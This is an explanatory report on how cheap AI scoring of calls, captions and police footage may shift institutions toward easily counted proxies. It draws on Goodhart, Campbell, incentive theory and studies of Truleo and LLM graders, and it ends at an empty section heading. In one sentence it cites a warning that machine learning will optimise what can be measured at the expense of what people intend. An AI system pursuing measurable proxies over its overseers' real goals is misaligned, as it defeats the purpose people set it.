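# How cheap AI measurement can shift institutions toward what is easy to count

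## What is the worry about cheap measurement, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

Artificial intelligence (AI) has made it cheap to score material such as essays, phone conversations and records of daily office work, which people once had to read, hear or watch to judge. Firms and governments can now have software grade all of it, when before they could afford to check a sample at most. The worry is that institutions will focus on the scores and neglect what the scores are meant to measure, such as learning, care and fair treatment. Economists and social scientists raised the same worry about statistics and targets decades before this software existed.

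Suppose a call centre handles complaints for an energy company. A supervisor used to listen to five of each employee's calls a month and talk them over afterwards. Now software transcribes every call and marks it out of 100, based on its length, the phrases the employee used and the customer's tone of voice. The mark is a metric, a number or grade produced by a fixed procedure and used to judge performance. It is also a proxy, a metric that stands in for something harder to observe. The company wants to solve customers' problems, but it cannot see directly whether each call did so. When it starts to pay a bonus to everyone who averages 85, that figure becomes a target, a value of the metric with a reward, penalty or decision attached.

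Some of what a good employee does barely affects the mark, such as being patient with a confused pensioner or honestly advising a customer that a cheaper tariff would do. These are hard-to-measure goods: people value them, but no affordable metric captures them well. The bonus can damage them through gaming, which means raising a metric in ways that do not serve its purpose, whether or not they break the rules. An employee might transfer angry customers to another department before their tone lowers the mark. Another might cheat nobody but stop ringing back people whose line dropped and stop writing notes for whoever takes the next call, because neither task earns marks. Economists would recognise this as effort diversion, in which time and attention move from unmeasured duties to measured ones. If managers go on to hire, train and budget by the mark, the whole centre gradually shifts from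 serving customers to producing good marks, which this report calls drift.

### Four early statements of the idea

The idea is usually called Goodhart's law, after a remark about monetary policy that the British economist Charles Goodhart made in 1975. In the early 1970s, central banks began setting targets for the money supply to control inflation. Money can be counted in several ways, and each country chose the measure that had until then moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, according to Goodhart's own account, which a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018). The oil shock and a boom and bust in property might explain part of the breakdown, but it looked worst for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that any regularity people observe in statistics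 "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant this as a humorous aside, based on limited observation and no deeper analysis, and he was surprised by its later fame.

The economist Steele (1999) pointed out in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that the remark concerns real regularities, not coincidences. These regularities depend on the institutions in force when the data were collected. In the call centre, a warm tone may well have gone with satisfied customers for years when nobody earned a bonus for sounding warm. Once the company pays for tone, the old data no longer describe the workplace.

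Donald Campbell, an American social psychologist, reached a harsher conclusion through evaluation research, the field that tests whether social programmes do what their sponsors intended. *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976) sets out what he called two pessimistic laws. The first is that the more people use a social statistic for decisions, the greater the pressure to corrupt it. The second is that the statistic also becomes more likely to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". This second law goes further than Goodhart did, because in Campbell's cases the work itself got worse, while the central banks had only lost a useful gauge.

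One of those cases was an employment office. When managers judged staff by the number of cases they handled, staff held quick interviews that placed people badly. When managers counted placements, staff concentrated on the easiest clients and neglected those who most needed help, which is called "creaming". In Texarkana, contractors who taught disadvantaged children were paid according to gains in test scores, and they taught the pupils the answers to items on the final test. Campbell also drew on the sociologist Jerome Skolnick's work on police departments, which superiors judged by the share of crimes solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more of the unsolved burglaries on the books, and Skolnick believed that many of these confessions were false. If he was right, this case illustrates both laws, because the pressure to solve crimes distorted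 the burglars' sentences as well as the statistic. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, though he took it seriously. He also forecast that the problem would get worse as quantitative evaluation became more common, and this forecast is the part of his paper most relevant to cheap AI scoring.

The best-known wording came two decades later from the British anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), her paper on the inspection of British universities, restates a line by Keith Hoskin, a writer on accountability. Strathern accepted that accountability matters, but she argued that inspection had acquired a life of its own that "jeopardizes the life it audits", and that it focused less on students' education than on the arrangements universities made for it. Her sentence is catchier than Goodhart's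 but less careful, because it covers every measure without exception, while Goodhart described a tendency in statistical relationships. Campbell had already named some apparent exceptions, including the American cost-of-living index, which seemed relatively immune to distortion even though it was regularly used in political decisions.

In a 1971 speech about marketing, earlier than any of these texts, the American sociologist Daniel Yankelovich described a different failure. He called it the McNamara fallacy, after the US defence secretary who had tried to run the Vietnam War by numbers. The article *Nothing matters* quotes his four steps. First, an organisation measures whatever is easy to measure, which Yankelovich thought acceptable as far as it goes. Second, it disregards everything else or assigns it an arbitrary number, which he called artificial and misleading. Third, it presumes that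 what is hard to measure is unimportant ("blindness"), and fourth, that it does not exist ("suicide"). O’Mahony (2017), who applied the fallacy to hospital mortality data and the targets of Britain's National Health Service, summarised it as the belief that what cannot be measured does not matter.

In Yankelovich's account, the people at the top can stop seeing anything but the figures, even when the figures are accurate and nobody is cheating or responding to an incentive. Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern, by contrast, describe figures that become unreliable because people act on them. Fixing one failure can cause the other. *En-risk to de-risk*, an article about measuring how ready people are to adopt new technologies, notes that putting a number on a neglected matter may relieve the McNamara fallacy but also set off Goodhart's law. A kindness score in the call centre would bring kindness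 to the manager's attention, but it would also give employees a reason to act out whatever the software counts as kindness.

### The argument as four claims

None of these sayings is enough to show that AI scoring will harm institutions. For the worry to hold, four things have to be true together, and evidence can count for or against each of them:

1. AI lowers the cost of measuring some things much more than others.
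2. Institutions attach rewards and decisions to what has become cheap to measure.
3. The goods that remain unmeasured lose effort and money.
4. The usual corrections come too late, or do not come at all.

The worry about cheap measurement assumes that AI lowers the cost of some measurements more than others. If software could measure a customer's lasting trust as cheaply as it times a call, managers would have no special reason to favour call times. The argument also requires comparing the validity of the metrics, meaning how well each one captures what it is meant to measure. Validity is different from consistency. Software might give a recorded call the same mark on every run, even if the mark reflects how polite the agent was rather than whether the customer got help. We can therefore conclude little from even a steep fall in the price of grading until somebody has checked what the grades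 measure.

Scores that nobody acts on probably do little harm. In Campbell's example from Chicago, people trusted the census more than the vote count, even though the the vote count was protected by far more elaborate precautions. Campbell thought they were right, because votes decided who got jobs, money and power, while politicians had until recently made little use of census data. The energy company could likewise use its marks only for training and leave them out of pay decisions. Bonus schemes, promotion rules, contracts and budgets are the places to check whether organisations show that restraint. One reason to expect that many will not is that managers are drawn to what the political scientist James Scott called legibility, a simplified order that lets a central authority see and steer what it governs.

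The claim that unmeasured goods lose out is the hardest to test, because researchers need evidence from another source, such as a special survey, an audit or a later outcome. Showing that a metric has become a worse guide is not enough, since this can happen without anyone being worse off. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) make this clear in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, which defines a Goodhart effect as the collapse, under optimisation, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. One of their examples is a teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking skills. Scores on two different tests will probably correlate less closely afterwards, but the overall result is not necessarily worse than it would have been without the training. Similarly, the call centre's marks might become a poor guide to service while service improved a little because everybody was trying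 harder. To show drift, a researcher would have to find that the return calls, the notes and the patience had declined.

Even a real decline may be brief, because customers leave, staff complain, journalists investigate and regulators step in. An outside evaluator exposed the contractors in Texarkana, and in a later experiment of the same kind the Seattle teachers' union acted as watchdog. But Goodhart pointed out that authorities that have set a target often want to show they have met it, so they may look away when the people they regulate manipulate the figures. A call-centre manager whose own bonus depends on the average mark has little reason to ask how the average rose. The evidence therefore has to establish how long correction takes. A company whose customers punish bad service within a few months has made an ordinary mistake, but if the decline lasts until the staff who remember the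 old service have gone, there may be nobody left who knows what to restore.

People and organisations carry out every step in this chain. Vendors cut prices, managers set bonuses, employees shift their effort, and customers or regulators respond or fail to respond. The argument doesn't require the software to have goals or intentions, and it would be the same if ten thousand unpaid clerks with stopwatches did the measuring. Campbell's own examples include Soviet factories that made the largest nails when planners measured output by weight and the smallest when they measured it by number, and Manheim and Garrabrant apply their categories to human systems as well as to algorithms. The argument is separate from worries about AI that pursues the wrong ends, although Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) joins the two by warning that machine learning will make people better at getting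 what they can measure.

### The case for measuring more

Defenders of measurement reply that it has often exposed neglect and improved services, and that critics forget what came before it. When the supervisor heard five calls a month, an employee who was curt with anyone who had a foreign accent could go undiscovered for years, and so could a favourite who did very little. A hospital that does not count infections cannot tell which ward needs help. Neglect is easy to hide where nobody measures, and it tends to fall on people who are poorly placed to complain. On this view, more measurement is one of the corrections, because software that covers every call will measure some of the goods that older metrics missed, and the gains will outweigh the loss from any effort that moves elsewhere.

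Campbell, despite his pessimism about indicators, agreed with much of this. He wanted more evaluation and complained that administrators resisted it. He observed that some of them felt they were playing God if they gave out scarce places by lottery, yet had no qualms about using their own "incompetent and partisan judgement". Where a programme had more eligible applicants than places, he saw merit in admitting people strictly by a score for need or eligibility. He expected this to cost little and to treat applicants more equitably, but administrators disliked it because they wanted to keep the discretion to make exceptions in particular cases. Critics of metrics usually want to protect that discretion, but Campbell's experience suggests that officials can also use it badly. A fair test of AI scoring therefore compares it with the supervisor the company actually had, including that supervisor's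 faults.

He did attach conditions. Evaluators should gather the judgements of staff, clients and their families, and where these contradict the numbers, distrust the numbers until somebody understands why. He also wanted his profession to refuse to evaluate individuals and to use its tools only on policies and programmes. His reasons were partly moral and partly practical, the practical one being that people whose careers are at stake have the means and motive to sabotage the evaluation. By that standard, the energy company could use its software to test whether a new script helps customers, but should not use the same marks to set an employee's bonus.

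## What has AI made cheaper to measure, and does it reach the goods that older metrics missed?

Software has long been able to time a call or count the words in a letter. Large language models (programs such as ChatGPT that learn from huge amounts of text and can follow written instructions) can also grade what somebody said or wrote. This has cut the price of grading to almost nothing, but people still have to decide what to grade and check whether the grades are right.

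### How a language model produces a score

Suppose the energy company wants to know whether its employees are patient with confused customers. Managers first have to choose a construct, the quality they want to measure, and decide what counts as patience on the phone. They then write a rubric, or scoring guide, which might give 0 for cutting the customer off and 3 for explaining the bill again in simpler words. Speech-recognition software transcribes each recording, and the company sends the model the transcript and rubric and asks for a score. Finally, people grade a few hundred of the same calls without seeing the model's scores, and the company compares the two sets. The same steps can be used for photographs and video, since some models accept images.

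The way a request is set up can change the marks an AI gives. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) noticed that when they asked ChatGPT to mark three criteria at once, it sometimes gave the same mark and justification for each, so they made a separate request for each criterion. They also limited the randomness of the output, because with more randomness ChatGPT occasionally departed from the grading guidelines.

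*Measurement in the Age of AI*, a lecture for economists by Dell and Rambachan (2026), describes measurement as a function *m* that turns a complicated reality *X* into a much simpler *m(X)*, as when a twelve-minute conversation is reduced to a patience score of 2. AI makes it cheap to apply such a function to millions of cases, but it does not settle what patience is. Building the function can still be expensive if it requires special training data. Where an ordinary model works well enough, a company can produce dozens of different patience scores for very little money, and the hard part becomes choosing among them.

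Consistent marks are fairly easy to get, because the company can hold the model, the rubric and the settings fixed. Validity is harder to achieve. Dell and Rambachan distinguish construct validity, which is whether the definition captures the concept, from observational validity, which is whether the procedure applies that definition correctly. If the rubric defined patience as never interrupting, a model might detect every interruption and still give full marks to an employee who listened in silence and then offered no help.

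Agreement among several models doesn't prove much either. Dell and Rambachan warn that models with similar designs, training data and prompts can make the same mistakes. They cite work by Bauman and colleagues, who repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 social-science studies and found that leading models produced incorrect conclusions for about 31% of the hypotheses. Bauman's team could also make virtually any result statistically significant by rewording the prompts, and a manager could do the same to make a department look good.

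### What workers did when they expected an AI grader

Almog and his co-authors tested whether people work differently when they expect a machine to judge their work. In November 2024 they recruited 208 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. Each person wrote captions of 150 to 400 characters for 20 pictures of daily life, such as a vendor squeezing oranges. The captions had to be interesting, effortful and accurate. The researchers told 105 participants, chosen at random, that ChatGPT would judge them, and told the other 103 that a human graduate would. Neither group knew about the other. Each participant received $8, plus $1 for every caption that ranked in the top 30% for its picture.

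ChatGPT and three graduate students then graded every caption, whichever judge its writer had expected. ChatGPT's grading cost $11.67, plus a day to write and run the script. The students took 54 hours each on average and cost $6,480 in total. Since each student graded every caption, it is fairer to compare ChatGPT with one student, who still cost about $2,160, or some 185 times as much.

| Average result | Expected a human judge | Expected ChatGPT |
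|---|---|---|
| Length of caption | 229 characters | 251 characters |
| Time per caption | 94 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Captions with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| ChatGPT's mark, out of 9 | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Students' mark, out of 9 | 4.97 | 5.07 |

The people who expected ChatGPT wrote more in less time, and they pasted text about twice as often, which the researchers took as a sign of outside help. ChatGPT gave their work lower marks, while the student graders gave it slightly higher ones. Length accounts for much of this disagreement. An extra 100 characters went with about one extra point from the students but only half a point from ChatGPT. Among captions of equal length, both preferred the work of people who had expected a human. The difference was between 12.1% and 20.5% of a standard deviation, depending on the measure of quality. If the marks follow a bell curve, that would move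 a median caption down to between the 42nd and 45th percentile.

Pasting does not explain the lower quality, because the students tended to give pasted captions higher marks. Motivation may partly explain it, since participants who expected a human grader said a high score would make them happier, apart from the money (4.41 against 4.09 on a five-point scale).

This is fairly modest support for the worry about cheap measurement. The expected judge influenced how long the captions were, so comparing captions of equal length is less clean than comparing the two random groups. On the students' raw marks, the AI-judged group did slightly better. The participants also had no unmeasured duties to neglect. But the criteria and the share of bonuses were the same for both groups, so naming a different judge was enough to change how people worked.

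### The case that AI can reach neglected goods

Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. A speed limit is a rule, which anybody with a radar gun can apply. A duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard, which fits many more situations but needs somebody to judge each one. Large organisations have often measured performance by crude rules because they could not afford to have somebody judge each case. Older software also relied on rules, which researchers had to write by hand to extract anything from a text. Neural networks, the technology behind language models, learn from examples instead, and Dell and Rambachan report that these networks outperform hand-written rules on many tasks.

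AI judgments of quality could remove some of the worst incentives. If a call centre rewards calls under six minutes, an employee can earn the reward by hanging up. If a model can reliably judge whether the employee gave the customer as much time as the problem needed, hanging up earns nothing, and over several hundred calls, being patient may be easier than faking it. A good standard only has to make gaming more trouble than doing the job, which a simple count, such as a usage quota for AI tools, rarely does.

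Language models can also help an organisation find problems it never thought to measure. Dell and Rambachan compare researchers who look only for concepts they can already specify to people who search for their keys under a lamppost. They suggest instead that researchers fix in advance a procedure for finding recurring themes in open-ended survey answers, but not the themes themselves. If the energy company ran such a procedure on ten thousand written complaints, it might discover how many customers had waited for a return call they never got. Call-grading software could not find this problem because it only grades calls that took place. A manager might once have read fifty of those complaints and, if two mentioned a missing return call, taken them for bad luck.

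Police work provides some of the best evidence that software can measure a neglected good. American officers' body cameras have recorded millions of hours of video, most of which nobody watches. In *Language from Police Body Camera Footage Shows Racial Disparities in Officer Respect*, Voigt, Camp and colleagues (2017) used people's ratings of sample remarks by officers to develop a method that scores respect automatically from transcripts. They applied it to 981 traffic stops that police in Oakland, California, made in one month. Officers spoke less respectfully to black drivers than to white ones, and the difference remained after the researchers controlled for the officer's race, the seriousness of the offence, and the location and outcome of the stop (Stanford News, 2017). Complaint files could hardly have shown this difference, because few drivers file a complaint about a slightly colder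 tone.

Jennifer Eberhardt, a Stanford psychologist who worked on the Oakland study, later led a team that analysed nearly 600 stops there. Their model could predict from roughly the officer's first 45 words whether the driver would end up handcuffed, searched or arrested, according to NHPR's *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos* (2024). Stops were more likely to escalate when the officer began with orders instead of a reason. University of Michigan's *AI analysis of police body-camera footage raises Constitutional concerns, racial disparities* describes how researchers used AI to examine thousands of recordings from New York. They found stops that officers had underreported, racial disparities, and widespread use of unclear language when officers asked for consent to a search. All these researchers analysed footage after the event, though, so the officers had no score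 to work towards during the stops.

### What happened when officers knew their scores

Several departments have since tried Truleo, commercial software that transcribes footage and rates how professionally officers behave. The small Californian city of Alameda paid $36,000 a year for it. Adams, McLean and Alpert (2026), in *Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence*, tested this kind of review in randomised trials at two large agencies, which NHPR identified as the police in Aurora, Colorado, and the sheriff's office in Richland County, South Carolina. In the department under a consent decree, a court-supervised agreement to reform, substandard professionalism fell significantly. In the agency without outside oversight, highly professional encounters became more frequent. According to an early summary, they nearly doubled among deputies who could see and respond to the ratings.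 The Denver Post reported that profanity, insults, threats and other inappropriate language dropped by 57% among 220 Aurora officers over six months. Aurora had let its $250,000 contract lapse by the time those results came out.

*AI, body‐worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers* describes a six-month trial in two smaller Arizona departments that gave weaker results. Officers whose footage went through Truleo were more likely to receive high professionalism ratings, but the difference was not statistically significant. Use of force fell significantly in one department and in some analyses of the two combined, though the combined result was sensitive to corrections for the number of comparisons.

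Truleo itself produced the professionalism ratings in Arizona, so they cannot show whether officers became more professional or only better at scoring well on its software. Adams told NHPR that the software awards points for professionalism when officers use more than 25 words to explain something. Some officers told the researchers that they were deliberately following its rules. A word count is a crude rule like those in older metrics, so an institution that buys an AI system to judge conduct may still get a crude rule instead of a broad standard.

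Adams wondered whether it matters if an officer has simply worked out what to do, without a change of heart. For swearing and threats it probably matters little, because drivers are better off without them whatever the officer's motive. It matters more for explanations, since an officer can reach 25 words without explaining anything. The fall in use of force is so far the less certain result. It would be better evidence than any professionalism score, because it does not depend on how Truleo interprets language.

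People are likely to get better at writing or talking for a machine judge when they can study its marks. Almog's participants could not, since each bonus depended on a ranking against everyone else, and those who expected ChatGPT to judge them earned lower marks from it. Truleo's co-founder says, as praise for the product, that officers "devour" their ratings and rewatch their footage like athletes after a game. Frequent feedback may well teach good habits, but officers also learn from it what raises their ratings. Schools have had the same problem with automated essay scoring.

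### Whose idea of respect does the score use?

A police department that replaced the 25-word rule with a proper standard would still have to decide whose standard to use. In *The Subjectivity of Respect in Police Traffic Stops*, Golazizian, Rahmati and colleagues (2026) drew on a sample of about 1,000 stops by the Los Angeles police. They recruited raters from three groups: people who had worked in law enforcement, people who had been arrested or imprisoned, and residents with neither background. The raters scored the respect shown by officers and drivers from 1 to 5 and explained their reasons. Group membership was the only personal characteristic of the raters that significantly predicted their scores; age, gender and race did not.

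The researchers therefore trained a model to predict how a particular rater would see a stop. They also wrote a rubric covering emotions, professionalism and communication, which a second model used to identify the elements of respect in each explanation. The best version scored 67.4% for officers and 69.9% for drivers on a measure that penalises both missing and invented reasons. This approach can show a police chief that two communities see the same stop differently, which an average would hide. But only two of the 27 raters had a history of arrest or imprisonment, so the results are weak evidence of how that community sees the police. The model also worked from transcripts alone, without the tone of voice, facial expressions or physical positioning that can make "sir" sound like an insult.

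A more ambitious proposal is to change how institutions describe what people value. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions lose information about values each time they pass it upwards. A person's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement metric for the software, then a count of daily users for the company, then quarterly revenue for investors. The paper also criticises two common ways of representing values. A list of preferences records what somebody chose but not why, so compulsive scrolling looks the same as friendship. Plain written principles convey more meaning but are often too vague to apply. For example, "be helpful" doesn't settle whether to give a student the answers to a take-home exam.

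Their alternative is "thick models of value". In philosophy, a thick term such as "cruel" both describes and judges an act, while "bad" only judges it. A thick model would set conditions for what counts as a value, without deciding which values people should hold. It might require that a value be part of living well rather than just a means to something else, that it arise from real situations or practices, or that people can explain why it improves on the value it replaces.

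Klingefjord and colleagues developed an early version in which a language model interviews people about difficult choices, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. It asks what they would focus on when wording the response. Participants who might otherwise have answered "pro-life" or "pro-choice" can then name things such as kindness or support. A care home could use similar interviews to learn what its residents mean by dignity before anyone writes a rubric for it, which is the stage of measurement where cheap grading helps least.

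Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few working examples. It also has not yet faced the pressure that spoils other measures. If a care home's funding depended on the interviews, its managers would have a reason to influence what residents said. Edelman and colleagues also warn that after a long conversation with an AI system, it is hard to tell a user's own preferences from suggestions the user merely accepted. They raise this as an objection to plain text, but an AI interviewer that helps people put their values into words runs a similar risk. A thick model would still be a proxy, though probably a better one than a count of daily users.

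### Who can afford to check the grader?

For now, checking an AI grader mostly means comparing it with people. *Artificial intelligence in police research* ran software on footage that trained observers had already coded for a trial of de-escalation training, then compared the results. Human judgment is an imperfect standard, though, as Almog's students showed by favoring length. Dell and Rambachan ask only that the criterion be explicit enough for others to inspect and dispute, not that humans have the last word. *Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work*, a civil-liberties review of Truleo, recommended independent testing of the product's claimed benefits.

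Such checks cost money, and Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of the whole economy on that fact. They imagine all tasks lined up from the easiest to automate (*i* = 0) to the hardest (*i* = 1). Each task has two costs:

- Cost to automate = *i* / *K*, where *K* stands for computing power and the knowledge that AI can draw on.
- Cost to verify = *w* × *t* / *S*, where *w* is the wage, *t* is the time before the true result becomes known, and *S* is the checker's experience.

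Firms automate a task when automating it costs less than the wage. People can afford to check the task when checking it costs less than a fixed budget. The "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that firms automate minus the share that people can afford to check. Suppose the first share is 40% and the second is 50%. The gap is then minus 10 percentage points. If *K* doubles, the automated share rises to 80% and the gap becomes 30 points, even though people can still afford to check 50% of tasks. Even a gap of zero would not mean that all automated work gets checked, because machines might do one half of the tasks while people could afford to check only the other half.

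The most useful part of this model for judging AI scores is the delay before results are known. A reader can check a caption in a minute, but it may take a year of bills to tell whether an employee recommended the right tariff to a customer, and it may take far longer to tell whether a teacher gave pupils a lasting understanding. Many hard-to-measure goods have similar delays, so an AI model can grade the conversation or the lesson long before anyone can check whether the grade was right.

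Catalini and colleagues prove that automation spreads to every task as *K* grows without limit, while human experience continues to limit checking. The proof is sound but follows almost directly from the cost formulas, since *K* lowers the cost of automation and does not appear in the cost of verification. They also let firms use AI to check AI, which appears to close the gap between what firms can automate and what they can check. To explain why this would fail, they assume that the two systems share blind spots and that this greatly speeds up the loss of alignment between what the AI does and what people intended. Dell and Rambachan's warning about shared errors makes some such effect plausible, but Catalini and colleagues assume a large one without estimating it from data.

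The theory also considers where future checkers will come from. If junior staff learn by doing routine work and AI takes over that work, *S* falls and checking becomes more expensive, unless firms pay for practice in some other way. Catalini and colleagues cite a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. That supports the claim that junior jobs are disappearing, but does not show that anyone has become worse at checking. Their prediction of a "Hollow Economy", with enormous measured output and little real benefit, is a conjecture about what happens if all these forces continue unopposed. They say better monitoring tools, training and liability rules could prevent it.

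The gap may be easier to manage for scoring than for the economy as a whole, because people do not have to check every score. Dell and Rambachan explain that researchers can use a well-chosen sample with both expert and machine grades to correct their estimates for a much larger collection, even when the machine's errors are systematic. Had Almog's three students graded a tenth of the captions, the bill would have been about $650. But this method corrects averages, so it could show the energy company that the software overrates patience across the call centre by a third of a point, but not which employees got the wrong mark. That is enough for testing a new script, the kind of use Campbell favoured, but not for setting anyone's bonus. If the company bases pay on the marks anyway, Goodhart's law will also apply to the comparison between machine and human grades, and the company will have to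 keep paying for new comparisons.

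## What does incentive theory predict when only some duties are cheap to measure?

Economists call the party who sets the rewards the principal and the party who does the work the agent. Early models gave the agent a single task, so the only problem was how to get enough effort from someone the principal could not watch. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave the agent several tasks, some easier to measure than others. Teaching to the test was one of their examples. Their model explains how a bonus for one duty can damage another without any cheating, and why a company may do best to pay no bonus even when it has an excellent metric.

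### One bonus and two duties

Suppose each employee at the energy company's call centre has two duties. The software marks how well they handle calls but does not track their follow-up, meaning return calls and notes. The company pays a fixed wage plus a bonus proportional to the mark, at a rate *a*. This is simpler than an all-or-nothing bonus for averaging 85, and harder to game. Holmström (2016) explains in *Pay For Performance and Beyond* that a salesperson who has already reached a monthly threshold, or has no hope of reaching it, may hold sales back until the next month. A constant rate removes this reason to wait because every extra sale earns the same.

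Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people may enjoy work up to a point and need incentives only beyond it, so the employee does a reasonable amount of both duties for the fixed wage alone. But effort on calls makes follow-up harder, and vice versa, because the employee has limited time and patience each day. The mark reflects effort on calls plus some noise, such as a run of furious customers. Since the employee dislikes an uncertain income, the company must also pay a higher fixed wage to compensate for the risk in the bonus.

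Once there is a bonus, the employee puts more into calls until any further effort would be more trouble than the bonus is worth. Follow-up then becomes more of a burden, and since nobody pays extra for it, the employee does less. The company wants the rate that gives the largest total surplus, which is the value of both duties minus the cost of the employee's effort and risk. It has to count the employee's costs because it pays for them through the wage. The best rate is:

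*a* = (*B1* − *B2* × *C12* / *C22*) / (1 + *r* × *s²* × (*C11* − *C12²* / *C22*))

- *B1* and *B2* are what the company gains from one more unit of effort on calls and on follow-up.
- *C11* is how quickly effort on calls gets more burdensome as the employee does more of it, and *C22* is the same for follow-up.
- *C12* is how much an extra unit of effort on one duty adds to the burden of the next unit on the other.
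- *r* is how strongly the employee dislikes risk.
- *s²* is the variance of the noise in the mark, so it is zero if the mark is exact.

The top of the fraction is the net value of one more unit of effort on calls. When the employee adds that unit, follow-up falls by *C12* / *C22* units, each worth *B2* to the company. The bottom shrinks the bonus to allow for risk. The extra unit costs the employee *a*, because the employee works until the cost of one more unit equals the bonus for it. To get that unit, the company must raise the bonus rate by *C11* − *C12²* / *C22*, which adds *a* × *r* × *s²* times that amount to the cost of risk. Setting the net value equal to the sum of these two costs and solving for *a* gives the formula.

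How a bonus for calls affects follow-up depends on the sign of *C12*. If it is negative, doing more of one duty makes the other easier, perhaps because good notes help with the next call. A bonus for calls then increases follow-up as well, and the company should pay a higher rate than it would if follow-up did not exist.

### When the best bonus is zero

Suppose *C11*, *C22* and *r* are 1, *C12* is 0.5, and each unit of effort is worth 1 on calls and 2 on follow-up. Both efforts are measured relative to what the employee would do without a bonus, so a negative number means neglect. The top of the fraction is then 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. Each extra unit of effort on calls reduces effort on follow-up by half a unit. Because follow-up is worth twice as much per unit, the loss cancels the gain, and the best bonus is zero however exact the mark is.

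A company that ignores follow-up treats *B2* as zero and chooses a rate of 1 / (1 + 0.75 × *s²*). The table shows the results as its software improves. The last two columns include the costs of effort and risk.

| Noise variance | Bonus rate | Change in effort on calls | Change in follow-up | Gain the company believes it makes | True result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | +0.33 | −0.17 | +0.17 | −0.17 |
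| 1 | 0.57 | +0.76 | −0.38 | +0.38 | −0.38 |
| 0 | 1.00 | +1.33 | −0.67 | +0.67 | −0.67 |

If one unit of money is £100 a month, the loss rises from about £17 to £67 per employee as the noise disappears. With an exact mark, the better calls are worth 1.33 and the missing follow-up would have been worth the same, so the company has paid for 0.67 of extra effort and gained nothing. With a noisy mark, the cost of risk had kept the bonus small and so limited the damage. Software that grades every call instead of five a month removes much of this protection, because good and bad luck average out over hundreds of calls. (There is also a force in the other direction: Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, argue that when workers themselves use AI, performance measures reveal less about their effort.)

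Undervaluing follow-up causes the harm, and the exact mark magnifies it. If follow-up were worth 0.5 per unit instead of 2, the same careless company would gain 0.33 from an exact mark, and if it were worth 1, the company would break even. In this model, a company that values follow-up correctly can never lose from a more exact mark, because it can leave the mark out of pay. For example, if follow-up is worth 1 and the company knows it, the company sets a rate of 0.125 and gains 0.04 when the noise variance is 4. With an exact mark, it sets a rate of 0.5 and gains 0.17.

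The model also supports measuring neglected goods. If the software could measure follow-up exactly too, then with the original values the company would pay a rate of 1 for calls and 2 for follow-up, and gain 2 units per employee. An exact measure of calls alone gained it nothing. Employees would put all their extra effort into follow-up and do no more on calls than before the bonus.

### Companies that leave a good metric unused

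Holmstrom and Milgrom developed the model partly to explain why so many employees are on fixed pay even where employers have good measures of their work. Home renovation contracts, for example, rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and anybody can check the date. Such bonuses are common in commercial construction. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that commercial buyers can specify and check the quality of the work, while a homeowner cannot measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. If these matter enough, the best contract pays a flat fee, even to a builder who does not mind risk. They acknowledge that the reason may instead be that homeowners change their plans so often that a deadline would lapse anyway.

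Fast-food chains are a similar case. When Holmstrom and Milgrom wrote, firms such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and kept the remainder, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus for sales or profit. The chains could presumably count sales equally well in both kinds of restaurant. But a franchisee owns the business and loses money if it runs down, while a manager with a sales bonus might neglect its long-term value.

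These examples count against the assumption that institutions will reward whatever becomes cheap to measure. But they are not tests of it, and the chains had probably had years to learn how sales bonuses affect a restaurant. A company that bought its call-grading software last spring has no such experience, and the software's reports will not show that employees have stopped following up.

### Exact measures of the wrong thing

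So far, raising the mark has required real effort on calls. Some measures also reward worthless effort. The economist George Baker analysed such distorted measures in 1992, and Holmström gives a simple version. In it, the score has no noise, and an agent can raise it equally through real work or manipulation, but the principal values only the real work.

Suppose an agent can both do real work, worth 1 per unit, and manipulate the score, which is worth nothing. Each activity costs half the square of the effort put into it. At a bonus rate *a*, the agent does *a* units of each, so the net gain is *a* − *a²*. This is largest at a rate of 0.5, where it is 0.25. A rate of 1 would be best if nobody could manipulate the score, but here the net gain is zero because the cost of manipulation cancels the gain from real work. Agents with moral scruples will manipulate less, so a principal who employs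 them can offer a higher rate.

In Baker's original version, agents know more than the principal about when the score and the value diverge. An experienced employee can tell which callers will respond to flattery and which need twenty minutes of help, and can spend effort where it raises the score most. The principal therefore has to ask whether the actions that raise the score also raise the value. An AI grader that scores every call consistently removes some of the noise but doesn't remove this distortion.

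Wells Fargo, an American bank, gave its branch managers strong incentives to sell extra products to existing customers and measured their performance daily. As the bank raised its sales goals, some managers opened accounts without customers' knowledge. Holmström reports that these accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million and cost customers an estimated $2.50 each. The bank paid $185 million in penalties, and thousands of employees, eventually including the chief executive, resigned or lost their jobs. Holmström considers the damage to the bank's reputation by far the greatest harm it suffered. The bank could count new accounts exactly, but the count no longer indicated whether customers wanted them.

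### A test with hidden inspectors

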